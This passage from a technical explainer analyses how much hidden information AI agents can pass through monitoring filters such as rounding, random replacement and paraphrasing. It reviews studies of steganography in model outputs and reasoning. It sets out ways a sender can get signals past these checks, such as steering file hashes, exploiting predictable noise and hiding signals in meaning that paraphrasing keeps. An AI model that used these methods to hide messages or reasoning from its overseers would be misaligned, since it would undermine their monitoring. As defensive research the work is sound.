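As with order quantities, removing each further bit doubles the error. Merging only a few values barely disrupts the channel. With 255 levels instead of 256, the receiver still read more than 99% of the hidden bits correctly. Rounding only part of the image also leaves a channel. When the filter rounded one randomly chosen colour of each pixel to 128 levels, the receiver correctly read 83% of the bits hidden in the lowest binary digit of the blue value. If the errors fall evenly on zeros and ones, each hidden bit delivers about 0.35 bits of information.

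Rounding to 64 levels defeats the two hiding methods in the table, but it leaves 6 of the 8 bits in every colour value. Metere acknowledges that a sender can move its message to the third-lowest bit and get it all through. A small image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values, which at one bit each could hold 384 keys of 128 bits. Rounding to 32 levels would stop this too, but according to Metere, the changes would then be on the edge of visibility in bright and medium-bright areas.

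The average brightness of each image is another channel. The monitor cannot close it without making dark and bright charts look the same, so it adjusts each image to one of eight brightness levels, which limits this channel to 3 bits per image. A sender that used only brightness would need at least 43 images to send a 128-bit key.

A batch of images can also carry information through its order, up to 4.6 bits for four images. The monitor sorts them by a hash, a kind of fingerprint calculated from each file. A sender that can run code can still control the order by making small changes to the files until their hashes sort the way it wants, which takes about 24 tries on average for four images. This doesn't require breaking the hash function, which Metere argues is the only way to control the order. A receiver that can read the complete files learns nothing extra from the order, but one that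 only recognizes which picture is which can still learn something from it.

Images with a valid digital signature from an approved program skip all these steps, so that the monitor does not degrade legitimate charts and screenshots. The signature proves only which program made the image, so the numbers in a signed chart can still carry a message if the agent chose them.

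## Randomizing actions, and the least leakage for a given loss

Rounding changes a given action the same way every time. A filter can also change actions at random, as the third user of Millen's machine does by flipping the bit. The receiver may then see any possible action, but it cannot be sure that the sender chose that action.

### Replacing choices at random

Suppose the company's filter tosses a fair coin for each order. On heads, it keeps the supplier the purchasing agent chose. On tails, it draws one of the eight suppliers at random. The draw picks the agent's choice one time in eight, so that choice reaches the receiver with probability 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. Each of the other seven suppliers appears with probability 1/16.

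Whichever supplier the agent chooses, the uncertainty about what the receiver will see is

H(Y|X) = 9/16 × log₂ (16/9) + 7/16 × log₂ 16 = 2.22 bits

The entropy of the observation, H(Y), is at most 3 bits, which the agent reaches by using all eight suppliers equally often. The capacity is therefore 3 − 2.22 = 0.78 bits per order.

| Orders with a random draw | Capacity (bits per order) | Agent's choice gets through | Expensive orders, if the agent asks only for cheap suppliers |
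|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.33 | 91% | 5% |
| 25% | 1.63 | 78% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 56% | 25% |
| 75% | 0.23 | 34% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 12.5% | 50% |

A single order is now an unreliable signal, but the agent can still communicate reliably by repeating it. Suppose the agent asks for the same supplier 30 times in a row, and the receiver picks the supplier it sees most often. The chance that a particular wrong supplier appears at least as often as the right one is at most 0.75³⁰. The chance that any of the seven wrong suppliers does so is at most about one in 800.

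Repetition takes 30 orders to send 3 bits. Better codes spread each part of the message over many orders and can get close to 0.78 bits per order. At that rate, a 128-bit key takes about 164 orders, or a week, compared with 43 orders without the filter. As with random delays, the total leak keeps growing as long as the agent operates.

Noise is a weaker defence when the receiver needs only one guess. The receiver's chance of guessing the agent's choice correctly rises from 1/8 to 9/16 after seeing one order, a factor of 4.5, so the min-capacity is 2.17 bits. The coin toss removes about three-quarters of the ordinary capacity but only about a quarter of the min-capacity.

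### Keeping the randomness from both agents

These figures assume that neither agent knows the filter's random draws. As in Millen's machine, noise that either agent can predict removes less information, or none.

Suppose the purchasing agent knows in advance which of its next n orders the filter will replace, and with which suppliers. The two agents can sort all 8ⁿ possible sequences of suppliers at random into groups, one for each message. If each group has somewhat more than 8^(n/2) sequences, it almost certainly contains one that matches the n/2 suppliers the filter will force. The agent asks for that sequence, which arrives unchanged, and the receiver looks up the sequence's group to find the message. There are about 8^(n/2) groups, so each order carries about 1.5 bits instead of 0.78.

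The receiver gains just as much if it can see which orders the filter replaced, for example in a log. It can ignore those orders and read 3 bits from each of the others, which again averages 1.5 bits.

Knowing the noise can help a sender even when it is allowed to change its actions only slightly. *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, by Cohen and Lapidoth, extends a result by Costa in which a sender with limited power transmits through two sources of interference and knows one of them in advance. For the noise the paper studies, the interference the sender knows does not reduce the capacity, even though the receiver does not know it.

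The filter therefore needs a source of random numbers that neither agent can predict or influence. A generator seeded with the time of the order would be unsuitable, because the agent placing the order can choose the time.

### Randomizing among equivalent actions

Drawing from all eight suppliers is expensive. If an honest agent chooses only cheap suppliers and the filter replaces half the choices, a quarter of the orders go to expensive suppliers. The filter can reduce this cost if it is given a list of which suppliers are equally good.

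Suppose it replaces each cheap supplier the agent picks with one chosen at random from the four cheap suppliers, and does the same with the four expensive ones. The agent's choice within each group then has no effect, which removes 2 of the 3 bits without raising the company's costs. Only the choice between cheap and expensive remains, and it carries 0.29 bits per order if 5% of orders go to expensive suppliers.

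If the company never needs an expensive supplier, the filter can always draw at random from the cheap ones, and the capacity of the supplier choice is zero. Always using the same cheap supplier would also make the capacity zero, but the random draw keeps the company from depending on one supplier.

The agent must not be able to repeat the draw. If it can cancel an order and place it again, it can keep doing so until its preferred supplier comes up, which takes four tries on average. The filter can prevent this by keeping the same draw when the agent resubmits an order.

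### A database in which anyone can veto an update

Noise usually causes some loss, which Moskowitz and Kang calculate for a database that keeps copies of unclassified data at higher security levels. An unclassified user (Low) can change an entry only if all the users agree. Low sees only whether the update succeeded.

A user with access to secrets (High) can signal a 1 by vetoing the update, and this signal always arrives. To signal a 0, High votes for the update. But 13 other users also vote, and if any of them vetoes it, Low reads a 1 by mistake. If each vetoes with probability p, the chance that none of them does is

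a = (1 − p)¹³

If High votes for the update a share u of the time, Low sees it succeed with probability ua. The mutual information is

I(X;Y) = h(ua) − u·h(a)

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The best choice of u gives the capacity

C = log₂ (1 + a(1 − a)^((1−a)/a))

With p = 0.1, a is 0.25. High sends the most information by voting for the update 38% of the time, which gives a capacity of about 0.15 bits per tick (the time one vote takes). Without vetoes from the others, the capacity would be 1 bit per tick.

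The vetoes also delay an honest Low. Its update succeeds only if all 15 users agree, so the mean wait is 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ ticks. This is 1 tick without vetoes and 4.9 ticks at p = 0.1.

| Chance that each user vetoes | Capacity (bits per tick) | Mean wait for an honest update (ticks) | Bits High can send during that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.73 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
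| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28.4 | 0.84 |

Moskowitz and Kang point out that the system could add vetoes on purpose to reduce the capacity. But this barely changes the last column, because the vetoes slow High and the honest users by similar factors. Adding vetoes helps if the secret soon loses its value, but much less if the database has to complete a fixed number of updates, however long they take.

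### The least that any filter can let through

The database leaves open whether a better filter could have removed as much information at a lower cost. Shannon's rate-distortion function gives a limit for all filters at once. Let X be the action an honest agent intends and d(x,y) the damage from replacing action x with y, which engineers call distortion. If the average distortion may not exceed D, the least information a filter can let through is

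R(D) = min I(X;Y), taken over all filters p(y|x) with average distortion at most D

The limit depends on how often the agent intends each action. A sender that chooses actions with different frequencies may get more information through the same filter, so the filter's capacity is at least R(D).

Suppose the agent uses all eight suppliers equally often and every change of supplier does the same damage. D is then the share of orders in which the filter changes the supplier. Someone who sees the final supplier may still be unsure whether the filter changed it and, if so, which of the seven others the agent wanted. These two uncertainties give

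H(X|Y) ≤ h(D) + D log₂ 7

and since H(X) is 3 bits,

I(X;Y) ≥ 3 − h(D) − D log₂ 7

The coin-toss filter changes the supplier in 7/16 of orders. For D = 7/16, the formula gives 0.78 bits, which is exactly the filter's capacity. No filter that changes the supplier in 7/16 of orders or fewer can let less through.

Merging the suppliers into four pairs, and sending all of each pair's orders to one of its suppliers, changes half the choices and still lets through 2 bits. A random filter that also changes half the choices can bring the capacity down to 0.60 bits. The min-capacity is 2 bits for both, because the receiver can correctly guess the agent's choice half the time. Random replacement therefore limits a long message much more than merging does, but it doesn't make a single choice any harder to guess.

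A filter can also combine the two methods by collecting many orders and replacing the whole sequence with the nearest one on a fixed list. By Shannon's theory, a list of slightly more than 2^(nR(D)) sequences is enough for n orders when n is large. This filter needs no random numbers, and the length of the list limits any sender's code to about R(D) bits per order by either measure. But the company would have to wait for the whole batch before placing its first order.

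The best random filter has a form similar to the best sender's frequencies under a cap on task loss:

p(y|x) = p(y)·2^(−βd(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here p(y) is how often the filter outputs y, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly the filter avoids damage. The coin-toss filter fits this formula because it passes on the agent's choice nine times as often as it picks each other supplier.

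For order quantities, rounding is already close to the limit. Blocks of 16 let through 4 bits with a typical error of 4.6 units. To find the least possible for the same error, we can again bound the uncertainty that remains about the intended quantity. Among all errors of a given typical size, a bell-shaped distribution has the most entropy, which is here

½ log₂ (2πe × 4.6²) = 4.25 bits

If all 256 quantities are equally common, any filter with this typical error therefore lets through at least 8 − 4.25 = 3.75 bits. Rounding lets through 4 bits, only a quarter of a bit more than this minimum. Adding bell-shaped noise of the same size gives a capacity of about 3.8 bits but a min-capacity of about 4.5 bits, compared with a min-capacity of 4 bits for rounding.

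The definition of damage can matter far more than the choice between rounding and noise. If every change of supplier counts as damage, a filter that does none lets through all 3 bits. If only a higher price counts, the filter can block all 3 by always picking a cheap supplier at random.

### A game with two distortion budgets

The rate-distortion limit accounts for only the filter's damage, but a sender that wants to avoid attention may also have to limit its own changes. *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (Moulin and O'Sullivan, 2003) combines both limits in a game. A hider embeds a message in innocent material, such as a photograph, with distortion of at most D₁. An attacker, here the company's filter, then alters the result with distortion of at most D₂ to destroy the message.

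The hiding capacity is the value of this game, the highest rate at which the receiver can reliably read the message when both sides play optimally. Moulin and O'Sullivan show that the attacker's best strategy solves a rate-distortion problem and the hider's solves a coding problem.

Wang and Moulin analyse a case in which the innocent material is a sequence of random bits. The hider may change a share D₁ of them, and the attacker a share D₂. Unless D₁ is too small compared with D₂, the capacity is

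C = h(D₁) − h(D₂) bits for each bit of the material

The formula follows from counting sequences. Changing a share D of n bits can turn one sequence into about 2^(n·h(D)) others. The codewords must be far enough apart that the receiver can still distinguish them after the attack, which leaves room for about 2^(n(1−h(D₂))) codewords. Each message needs about 2^(n(1−h(D₁))) of them, spread out so that one is close to any innocent material the hider may receive. Dividing the total number of codewords by the number needed per message gives about 2^(n(h(D₁)−h(D₂))) messages.

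If the hider may change 25% of the bits and the attacker 5%, the capacity is 0.52, compared with 0.81 without an attack. The attacker's best strategy is to flip each bit at random with probability D₂, the fraction of bits the attacker may change.

An AI agent often creates the material itself, so its output doesn't have to resemble an existing original. The formula then becomes 1 − h(D₂), the same as the capacity of Millen's machine. A filter that randomly flips 5% of the agent's two-way choices leaves a capacity of 0.71 bits in each. To remove all the hidden information, the filter has to replace every choice with a random one, which changes half of them on average. This does little harm if the two options mean the same thing, but otherwise it can ruin the agent's work.

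For numbers such as quantities, Cohen and Lapidoth prove that a filter can do better than just adding noise. Suppose the company's need typically varies by 10 units around its average, the agent may miss it by 2, and the filter may change the order by 5. If these variations are bell-shaped, a filter that only adds noise leaves a capacity of 0.107 bits per order. A better filter first moves each quantity about a quarter of the way towards the average, then adds slightly less noise. The total change is the same size, but Cohen and Lapidoth's formula gives a capacity of 0.083 bits per order.

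Cohen and Lapidoth's result also shows that a channel with zero capacity can still deliver most of its messages. The figures above assume that both sides respect their limits in every long run of orders. If the limits apply only on average over all runs, the capacity is zero, because the filter can set every quantity to the average in roughly one run in five and leave the other runs alone. No code is reliable against such a filter, even though about four messages in five arrive undamaged.

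In *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels*, Liu and Li (2026) assume that the attacker knows the code and the statistics of the innocent material, but not the message or the key that the hider and receiver share. In Moulin and O'Sullivan's version, the receiver also knows the attacker's strategy. Liu and Li require only that the strategy comes from a known set, and their results apply even to a single use of the channel. The message size they can guarantee shrinks as the set becomes more varied.

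Unlike this attacker, overseers usually don't have the code. Cohen and Lapidoth say the attacker needs the code's details to guarantee that nothing above the capacity gets through. If overseers have fixed a filter's behaviour in advance, the safer figure is the filter's ordinary capacity, which already allows for the best code.

Huo and Xiang (2026) extend the game to material in which several symbols have the same meaning in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*. The hider chooses only the meaning, and a fixed random mechanism picks one of the symbols that express it, just as the filter picks at random among equally good suppliers. They prove that, in a like-for-like comparison, this arrangement never has a higher hiding capacity than the original game. In their examples, merging symbols lowers the capacity.

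### Information that the task needs

A filter can remove a choice without loss only if the choice makes no difference to the task. If the company needs exactly 48 units, the order has to be for 48, and anyone who sees it may learn something about the company's plans.

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, study this trade-off for accidental leaks. Let S be the secret, X the useful data, which may depend on S, and Y a filter's output. They look for the filter that minimizes I(S;Y) while still delivering at least t bits of useful information, I(X;Y) ≥ t.

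A lower limit follows from splitting the useful information into the part that is about the secret and the rest:

I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y|S) ≤ I(S;Y) + H(X|S)

The leak is therefore at least t − H(X|S). If the secret plan determines the order quantity, H(X|S) is zero, and every useful bit reveals one bit of the plan. If the quantity also depends on 3 bits of unrelated detail, the first 3 useful bits may reveal nothing about the plan, but any beyond that must leak.

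A filter can sometimes pass on useful information without leaking anything about the secret, even when the secret and the data are related. Suppose a company places small orders only when it is shrinking, large ones only when it is growing, and medium ones in either case. If growth and shrinkage are equally likely given a medium order, and small and large orders are equally common, a filter can report whether an order is medium without revealing whether the company is growing or shrinking. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) gives the exact condition for such a leak-free message to exist. In this setting, there is always one if the useful data has more possible values than the secret. The message may still be of little use to a supplier, who needs to know how many units to send.

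These results assume a fixed relation between the secret and the useful data, but an agent that signals on purpose can change it. For example, the agent could agree with the receiver that a medium order means "growing", and the filter would then pass on the secret. With such a sender, all the information that gets through is a possible leak, whatever it would normally mean.

A task with one right answer restricts the sender more. In their incident-routing task, Pandey and colleagues compare two senders. Both always name the correct route out of 16, which takes 4 bits, and add one more bit. One sender draws this bit at random, while the other sets it to match a confidential fact. The messages, the receiver's actions and the quality of the work have the same distribution in both cases, but the second sender's messages also reveal one bit about the confidential fact.

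Pandey and colleagues remove the extra bit with a filter that replaces each message with a standard form of the route the receiver would have read from it. The receiver makes the same decisions as before. To signal anything beyond the correct route, the sender now has to choose a wrong one. If it does so in a share ε of messages, and the confidential fact is a yes-or-no matter that is evenly split for each route, the leak about that fact is at most

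2ε bits per message

even if the sender and receiver share a key. In their test, the sender chose the wrong route 1.4% of the time, so the limit was 0.028 bits. The guarantee requires someone to know the correct routes and measure the error rate. It also doesn't protect the 4 bits in the route itself.

### Leakage and usefulness in multi-agent systems

Blocking all sensitive data can make it hard for agents to cooperate. In 50 scenarios from *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for leaks between language-model agents, the task success rate fell to between 35% and 65% when the agents could share no sensitive data. The paper recommends letting agents share only the fields that the task needs.

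Current models also leak more than their tasks require. *SNEAK* (2026) asks a model to write a message from which an ally can identify a secret but an outsider cannot. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the outsider more, and no model consistently wrote messages that were very useful to the ally and leaked little. People wrote messages that were just as useful to the ally but leaked substantially less. The models' measured trade-off therefore partly reflects their limited skill, and the best possible trade-off must be at least as good as the one people achieved.

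The trade-off may not show up in individual replies. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trains agents to protect the interests of the person they represent, found almost no correlation between how useful a reply was and how much it leaked in any of its three models. This is consistent with the theoretical limits, which apply to the best possible filter. When a reply leaks more than it needs to, an agent can reduce the leakage without making the reply less useful.

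In a chain of agents, each one may add a leak of its own. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider N agents that each hold an independent secret and pass their output to the next agent. If each agent's output reveals at most ε bits about its own secret, they prove that the final output reveals at most

(2^N − 1)ε bits

about all the secrets together. For five agents at 0.1 bits each, that is 3.1 bits.

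This bound is correct but much too high if the agents' other inputs are independent of the secrets. The last agent then adds at most ε bits about its own secret. It can reveal no more about the earlier secrets than it received from the agent before it, by the data-processing inequality. Repeating the argument along the chain gives a limit of Nε, or 0.5 bits for the five agents. Asif and Amiri report that leakage in their experiments grew with the length of the chain, which the smaller limit also allows.

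They reduce the leak by training the agents to minimize

task loss + Σ βᵢ I(Oᵢ;Sᵢ)

where Oᵢ is an agent's output, Sᵢ is its secret and βᵢ sets how much that leak counts against performance. A second neural network estimates the mutual information by learning to tell real pairs of outputs and secrets from shuffled ones. Such training can reduce accidental leaks, but it doesn't put a hard limit on a sender whose code the second network fails to recognize.

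Adding noise between agents can also have diminishing returns. *Illusion* (2026) adds fake messages to hide which agents in a system communicate with each other. Going from zero to three fake connections lowered one attack's accuracy score by 30.1% and used about 1,000 more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Adding three more used roughly another 1,000 tokens but lowered the score by only a further 16.0%.

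A filter could spare honest messages by acting only on suspicious ones, but it would then depend on its detector. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested this with a filter that rewrites text. A more sensitive detector gave better protection but also made the filter change 35 of 104 responses that contained no hidden message. In their small test, random rewriting had no lasting advantage over a fixed method.

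## Paraphrasing text

A filter can draw at random among four equally good suppliers because the company can list them. Nobody can list every way of wording a note, but paraphrasing doesn't need a list. A second language model, the paraphraser, rewrites the agent's note with the same meaning, and the receiver sees only the new version. The more thorough the rewriting, the less of the agent's wording remains, but the meaning still reaches the receiver.

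Overseers have to trust the paraphraser not to take part in the signalling. They therefore usually pick a weaker model than the sender, one that can restate a text but is unlikely to recognize and preserve a hidden message.

### Wording and meaning

Let X be the agent's text, M its meaning and Y the rewritten text. Since the text determines its meaning, the information that gets through splits into two parts:

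I(X;Y) = I(M;Y) + I(X;Y|M)

I(M;Y) is how much the receiver learns about the meaning, and I(X;Y|M) is how much it can still learn about the wording once it knows the meaning. A perfect paraphraser would write the new text from the meaning alone, so I(X;Y|M) would be zero and the capacity would be the logarithm of the number of meanings the agent can choose from.

Suppose the purchasing agent's note, with its 20 choices between two phrases, also gives one of eight equally plausible reasons for the order. The note can then carry 23 bits, 20 in the wording and 3 in the reason. A perfect paraphraser removes the 20 bits in the wording, but it can't remove the other 3 without changing the note's meaning.

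Real paraphrasers keep some of the original phrases. Suppose a paraphraser keeps each of the 20 phrases with some fixed probability and otherwise picks between the two options with equal probability. If it keeps each phrase with probability 1/2, the wording can still carry 3.8 bits. This falls to 0.9 bits at 1/4 and 0.14 bits at 1/10. Halving the probability of keeping a phrase cuts the number of bits to about a quarter.

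As with other random filters, these figures hold only if the agent cannot predict the coin tosses. If the paraphraser always rewrote the same note in the same way, an agent with its own copy of the paraphraser could search for notes whose paraphrases differ from each other.

### The Roger and Greenblatt experiment

In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) measured how many hidden bits survive a paraphraser. They focused mainly on a model that hides steps of its own written reasoning and reads them back later, so the sender and receiver are the same model. Their method applies equally to two agents.

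They first showed that such hidden steps can be useful. They trained GPT-3.5 to hide one of 18 intermediate results in its answer, so each answer hid at most 4.2 bits. The model's answers then matched the user's political views 80% of the time, up from 54% without intermediate reasoning. In two of six training runs, the model did not learn to use the hidden step accurately.

To test the defence, Roger and Greenblatt gave a sender a question and a random string of bits to hide in its answer. A paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a receiver given the hiding method then tried to recover the string. They estimated the capacity from how often the receiver recovered the whole string. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers, before and after rewriting, by comparing them with reference answers.

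The questions were 256 open-ended instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset and 254 mathematics problems from the AQUA-RAT dataset. For the mathematics problems, GPT-4 judged the quality of the reasoning and ignored whether the final answer was correct.

Roger and Greenblatt built six hiding methods themselves rather than waiting for a model to invent one, and these methods could use ordinary programs as well as language models. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 was the sender and GPT-3.5 the paraphraser, to imitate a strong model that overseers suspect and a weaker one they trust. Two methods came from watermarking, which marks machine-written text by slightly shifting the probabilities of certain words. These two used Llama 2, a smaller open model, because they needed access to its word probabilities.

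Several methods hid multiple bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, the estimated hidden information was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the methods that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through the paraphrasing.

Llama 2's normal answers had an entropy of 783 bits on the open instructions and 521 bits on the mathematics problems. These figures are also the most a sender could signal per answer while perfectly matching the model's normal behaviour. The 2 bits left after rewriting are less than half a percent of either figure.

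At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 200-character note from the purchasing agent would carry about 0.6 bits. Sending a 128-bit key would then take about 213 orders, or nine days, compared with seven orders if the agent could use all 20 bits of wording.

### Using the question to limit the meaning

An ordinary paraphraser keeps all the information in an answer, including details irrelevant to the question. Roger and Greenblatt also tested context-aware paraphrasing, in which the paraphraser sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to answering it. This restricts what the sender can say as well as how it can word it.

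At the extreme, a paraphraser that ignored the sender's text and answered the question itself would let no hidden bits through, but it would waste the stronger model's work. Roger and Greenblatt checked whether context-aware paraphrasing did this. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4's answers kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers after GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. The paraphrased answers also scored better than answers for which GPT-3.5 wrote new reasoning with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The paraphraser was therefore passing on useful content from GPT-4's reasoning.

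A paraphraser may also copy a hidden message because it takes the message for part of the content. Suppose that the paraphraser and the receiver each notice an n-bit message a fraction q of the time, independently of each other. The message gets through when the receiver notices it and the paraphraser does not, so Roger and Greenblatt estimate the capacity as

n × q(1 − q) bits

A 30-bit message leaks 7.5 bits if each notices it half the time, and still leaks 2.7 bits if each notices it 90% of the time. To bring the leak below 1 bit, each would have to notice more than 96% of such messages.

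Roger and Greenblatt therefore added an evaluator that penalizes answers containing suspicious strings. This ruled out the most blatant method, but a sender that ran the same check on its own answers and replaced the suspicious ones with ordinary answers still transmitted about 2 bits on average.

### Which model comes first

Roger and Greenblatt assume that overseers fix the sender first and choose or train the paraphraser afterwards. They therefore leave out senders that exploit a particular paraphraser's weaknesses, for example by hiding instructions for it in the text or by using a text structure that it does not rewrite.

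The assumption fails if the sender is trained with the paraphraser running. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that a model trained this way might learn codes that survive paraphrasing. It suggests training the model without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is in use. If that leads to hidden reasoning, developers could train with one paraphraser and then switch to one that is as different as possible. But training with a paraphraser also pushes the model to write plainly, because reasoning that the paraphraser cannot follow becomes less useful.

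### What a weaker model cannot rewrite

The paraphraser has to be weaker than the sender, so there are some texts it cannot paraphrase. Roger and Greenblatt distinguish texts it cannot replace from texts it does not understand.

If an answer illustrates an abstract idea with an arbitrary example, the paraphraser may be unable to produce another good example, even if it detects that the choice could carry a message. A choice among 64 equally good examples carries 6 bits, and rewording the chosen example does not remove them. Large numbers can carry far more. Some cryptographic programs need a prime number hundreds of digits long, and a free choice among primes of up to 2,048 binary digits carries more than 2,000 bits. If the paraphraser cannot find another suitable prime, it has to keep the one in the text.

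A paraphraser of code, like a filter that uses standard forms, may be unable to determine which changes are safe. For example, confirming that two successive function calls can be swapped can require a deep understanding of the whole program.

Roger and Greenblatt suggest reducing these choices before the text reaches the paraphraser. An evaluator could penalize an answer that uses an unusual example where a standard one exists, or a prime that does not come from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could reduce the optional choices in a program.

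A more capable paraphraser would understand more, but overseers would have less reason to trust it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that a weak model might miss important things, while a copy of the suspected model might cooperate with it. They also describe a stronger form of rewriting that replaces any detail without a clear meaning to a human reader. For example, the paraphraser could replace a 20-digit number that did not follow from anything else with a random one. This would remove up to 66 bits of hidden information, but it would ruin the text if the number mattered.

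### What survives rewriting

The GPT-3.5 results come from codes that mostly relied on wording. Anwar and colleagues also tested signals in a text's format and meaning. They trained a language model to summarize loan applications, hide one bit (the applicant's nationality) in each summary, and make the loan decision that went with that bit. They did this for six codes, and the model always recovered the bit from summaries that had not been rewritten.

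The untrained version of the same model then rewrote 1,000 summaries for each code. A light paraphraser had instructions to keep all details and structure. An aggressive one had instructions to disrupt every possible hidden signal in formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the content. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Where the signal was | Correct after light rewriting | Correct after aggressive rewriting |
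|---|---|---|
| Format: headings | 100% | 61% |
| Format: lists | 96% | 74% |
| Wording: choice of a word | 84% | 38% |
| Wording: sentence structure | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning: topics covered | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning: interpretation of facts | 100% | 100% |

Light rewriting removed only one of the six signals. Aggressive rewriting weakened all four signals in format and wording but barely affected the two in meaning. Anwar and colleagues argue that this follows from the purpose of paraphrasing, since a paraphraser that preserves the meaning must also preserve a signal in the meaning.

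The accuracies may understate how much information survives paraphrasing. The model was trained only on original summaries, and one trained on rewritten summaries might do better. The 38% accuracy is the clearest example, because a receiver that reversed every guess would be right 62% of the time. For the two formatting signals, a filter that standardizes all headings and lists would be more reliable than either paraphraser.

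However, Anwar and colleagues planted these signals by training on clear examples. They note that codes a model develops by itself may be less clearly defined and easier to disrupt. They also note that loan summaries leave more room than mathematical reasoning for signals carried by the meaning of the text.

Two other studies point to further limits of paraphrasing. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that signals carried by the structure of reasoning survive ordinary rewriting better than signals in keywords, though a paraphraser told what to look for removes much of the structural signal. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that agents given repeated feedback on whether they had succeeded learned to communicate even though a paraphraser rewrote every message.

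The second finding weakens the assumption that overseers can choose the paraphraser last. The agents in that study had fixed weights, as Roger and Greenblatt require, but each kept a record of earlier rounds and could use it to adapt to the paraphraser. Clearing that record between tasks would remove this way of learning, but many agents need their history to do their work.

### Making a signal readable instead of removing it

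Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase coded reasoning about a series of coin flips. They rewarded it when the paraphrase was nearly as useful to an outsider who did not know the code as to the model that wrote the original reasoning, and penalized it for changing that model's answer. The trained paraphraser almost closed the steganographic gap, their measure of how much more useful a text is to someone who knows the code.

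It did so mainly by putting the hidden content into words that the outsider could use. The same information still gets through, so the capacity need not fall, but overseers can now read it. That helps if they want to check the reasoning, but not if the company wants to keep its files from the second agent.

Developers also use paraphrasing to test whether a model depends on hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues describe one such test from Anthropic's system card for its model Mythos. Anthropic trained two copies of an earlier version of the model, one on the finished model's reasoning and the other on paraphrases of it. The two copies performed similarly, which suggests that the exact wording was not essential.

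Anwar and colleagues object that a similar result after paraphrasing can mean either that there was no code or that the code survived. A different result is also ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have removed either a code or useful content. Their loan summaries contain examples of both problems.

### What rewriting costs

Roger and Greenblatt found that rewriting barely lowered the quality of mathematical reasoning. On open-ended instructions, it lowered the scores of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8%. They expected larger losses where the exact wording matters, as in poetry or in editing a text for clarity.

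At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's answers added 5% to the cost. It also added about 50% to the response time, because GPT-3.5 was about twice as fast as GPT-4. The delay matters most when each agent in a chain has to wait for the one before it.

Newer studies show errors and omissions that these averages can hide. In Anwar and colleagues' tests, the light paraphraser preserved the content of 97% of summaries, and the aggressive one only 84%. One rewritten summary presented annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly expenses. Others replaced exact amounts with vague descriptions or left them out.

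These errors also favoured accepting loans. The details lost in rewriting were often ones that counted against the applicant. On 2,000 summaries without a hidden signal, aggressive rewriting lowered the overall accuracy of loan decisions only from 69% to 66%, but accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on loans that should be rejected and rose from 71% to 74% on loans that should be accepted.

Dineen and colleagues also found changed facts in rewritten security updates. They judged that only 28 of 160 rewrites were faithful to the original update and that the underlying report also supported that update. This test is stricter than checking the rewriting alone, because some of the original updates already made claims that went beyond the report.

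Paraphrasing a model's reasoning partway through can make the model less careful. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open models. For mathematics, they used 600 problems that every model could solve. They stopped each model partway, had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, and let the original model continue from the paraphrase.

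The models usually still reached the right answer, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than the other six changes in the study, which included inserting false facts and random characters. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in normal reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased reasoning and about 8% in the text the models wrote next.

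With fewer expressions of doubt, seven of the nine models also stopped sooner, writing 22% to 62% less than before. This saves computing but leaves less room to catch mistakes. The other two wrote more than three times as much, although one of them did so after every type of change. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the share of logic problems that the models usually solved by about 3 percentage points.

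The paraphraser had treated these expressions as wording, but they affected how the model continued. Removing them matters little to someone who reads only the conclusion. Zhou and May rewrote finished reasoning and asked the models to work out the answer from it. Accuracy stayed within about 1% of its level with the original reasoning, whereas leaving out the reasoning lowered it by 20 to 43 percentage points. Paraphrasing therefore seems to reduce accuracy least when it happens once, after the reasoning is finished.

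### How often to rewrite

A message between two agents needs to be paraphrased only once, because the receiver never sees the original. To stop a model from passing hidden notes to itself, the paraphraser has to rewrite the reasoning while the model is still producing it.

Sheffield and colleagues expect this to take much more computation when the rewriting is frequent, because the model can't reuse its stored computations for text that has changed. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and the paraphraser rewrites everything so far after every 100 tokens. The model then has to process 100 tokens of rewritten text the first time, 200 the second time, and so on, up to 10,000 the last time. In total it processes 505,000 tokens, about 50 times the length of the reasoning, and the paraphraser has to write just as many.

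Rewriting every 1,000 tokens reduces the total to 55,000 tokens, but it lets the model write more text between rewrites. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model could do a lot of hidden reasoning in that text and then state the result openly. The result would survive paraphrasing even though the hidden steps would be lost.

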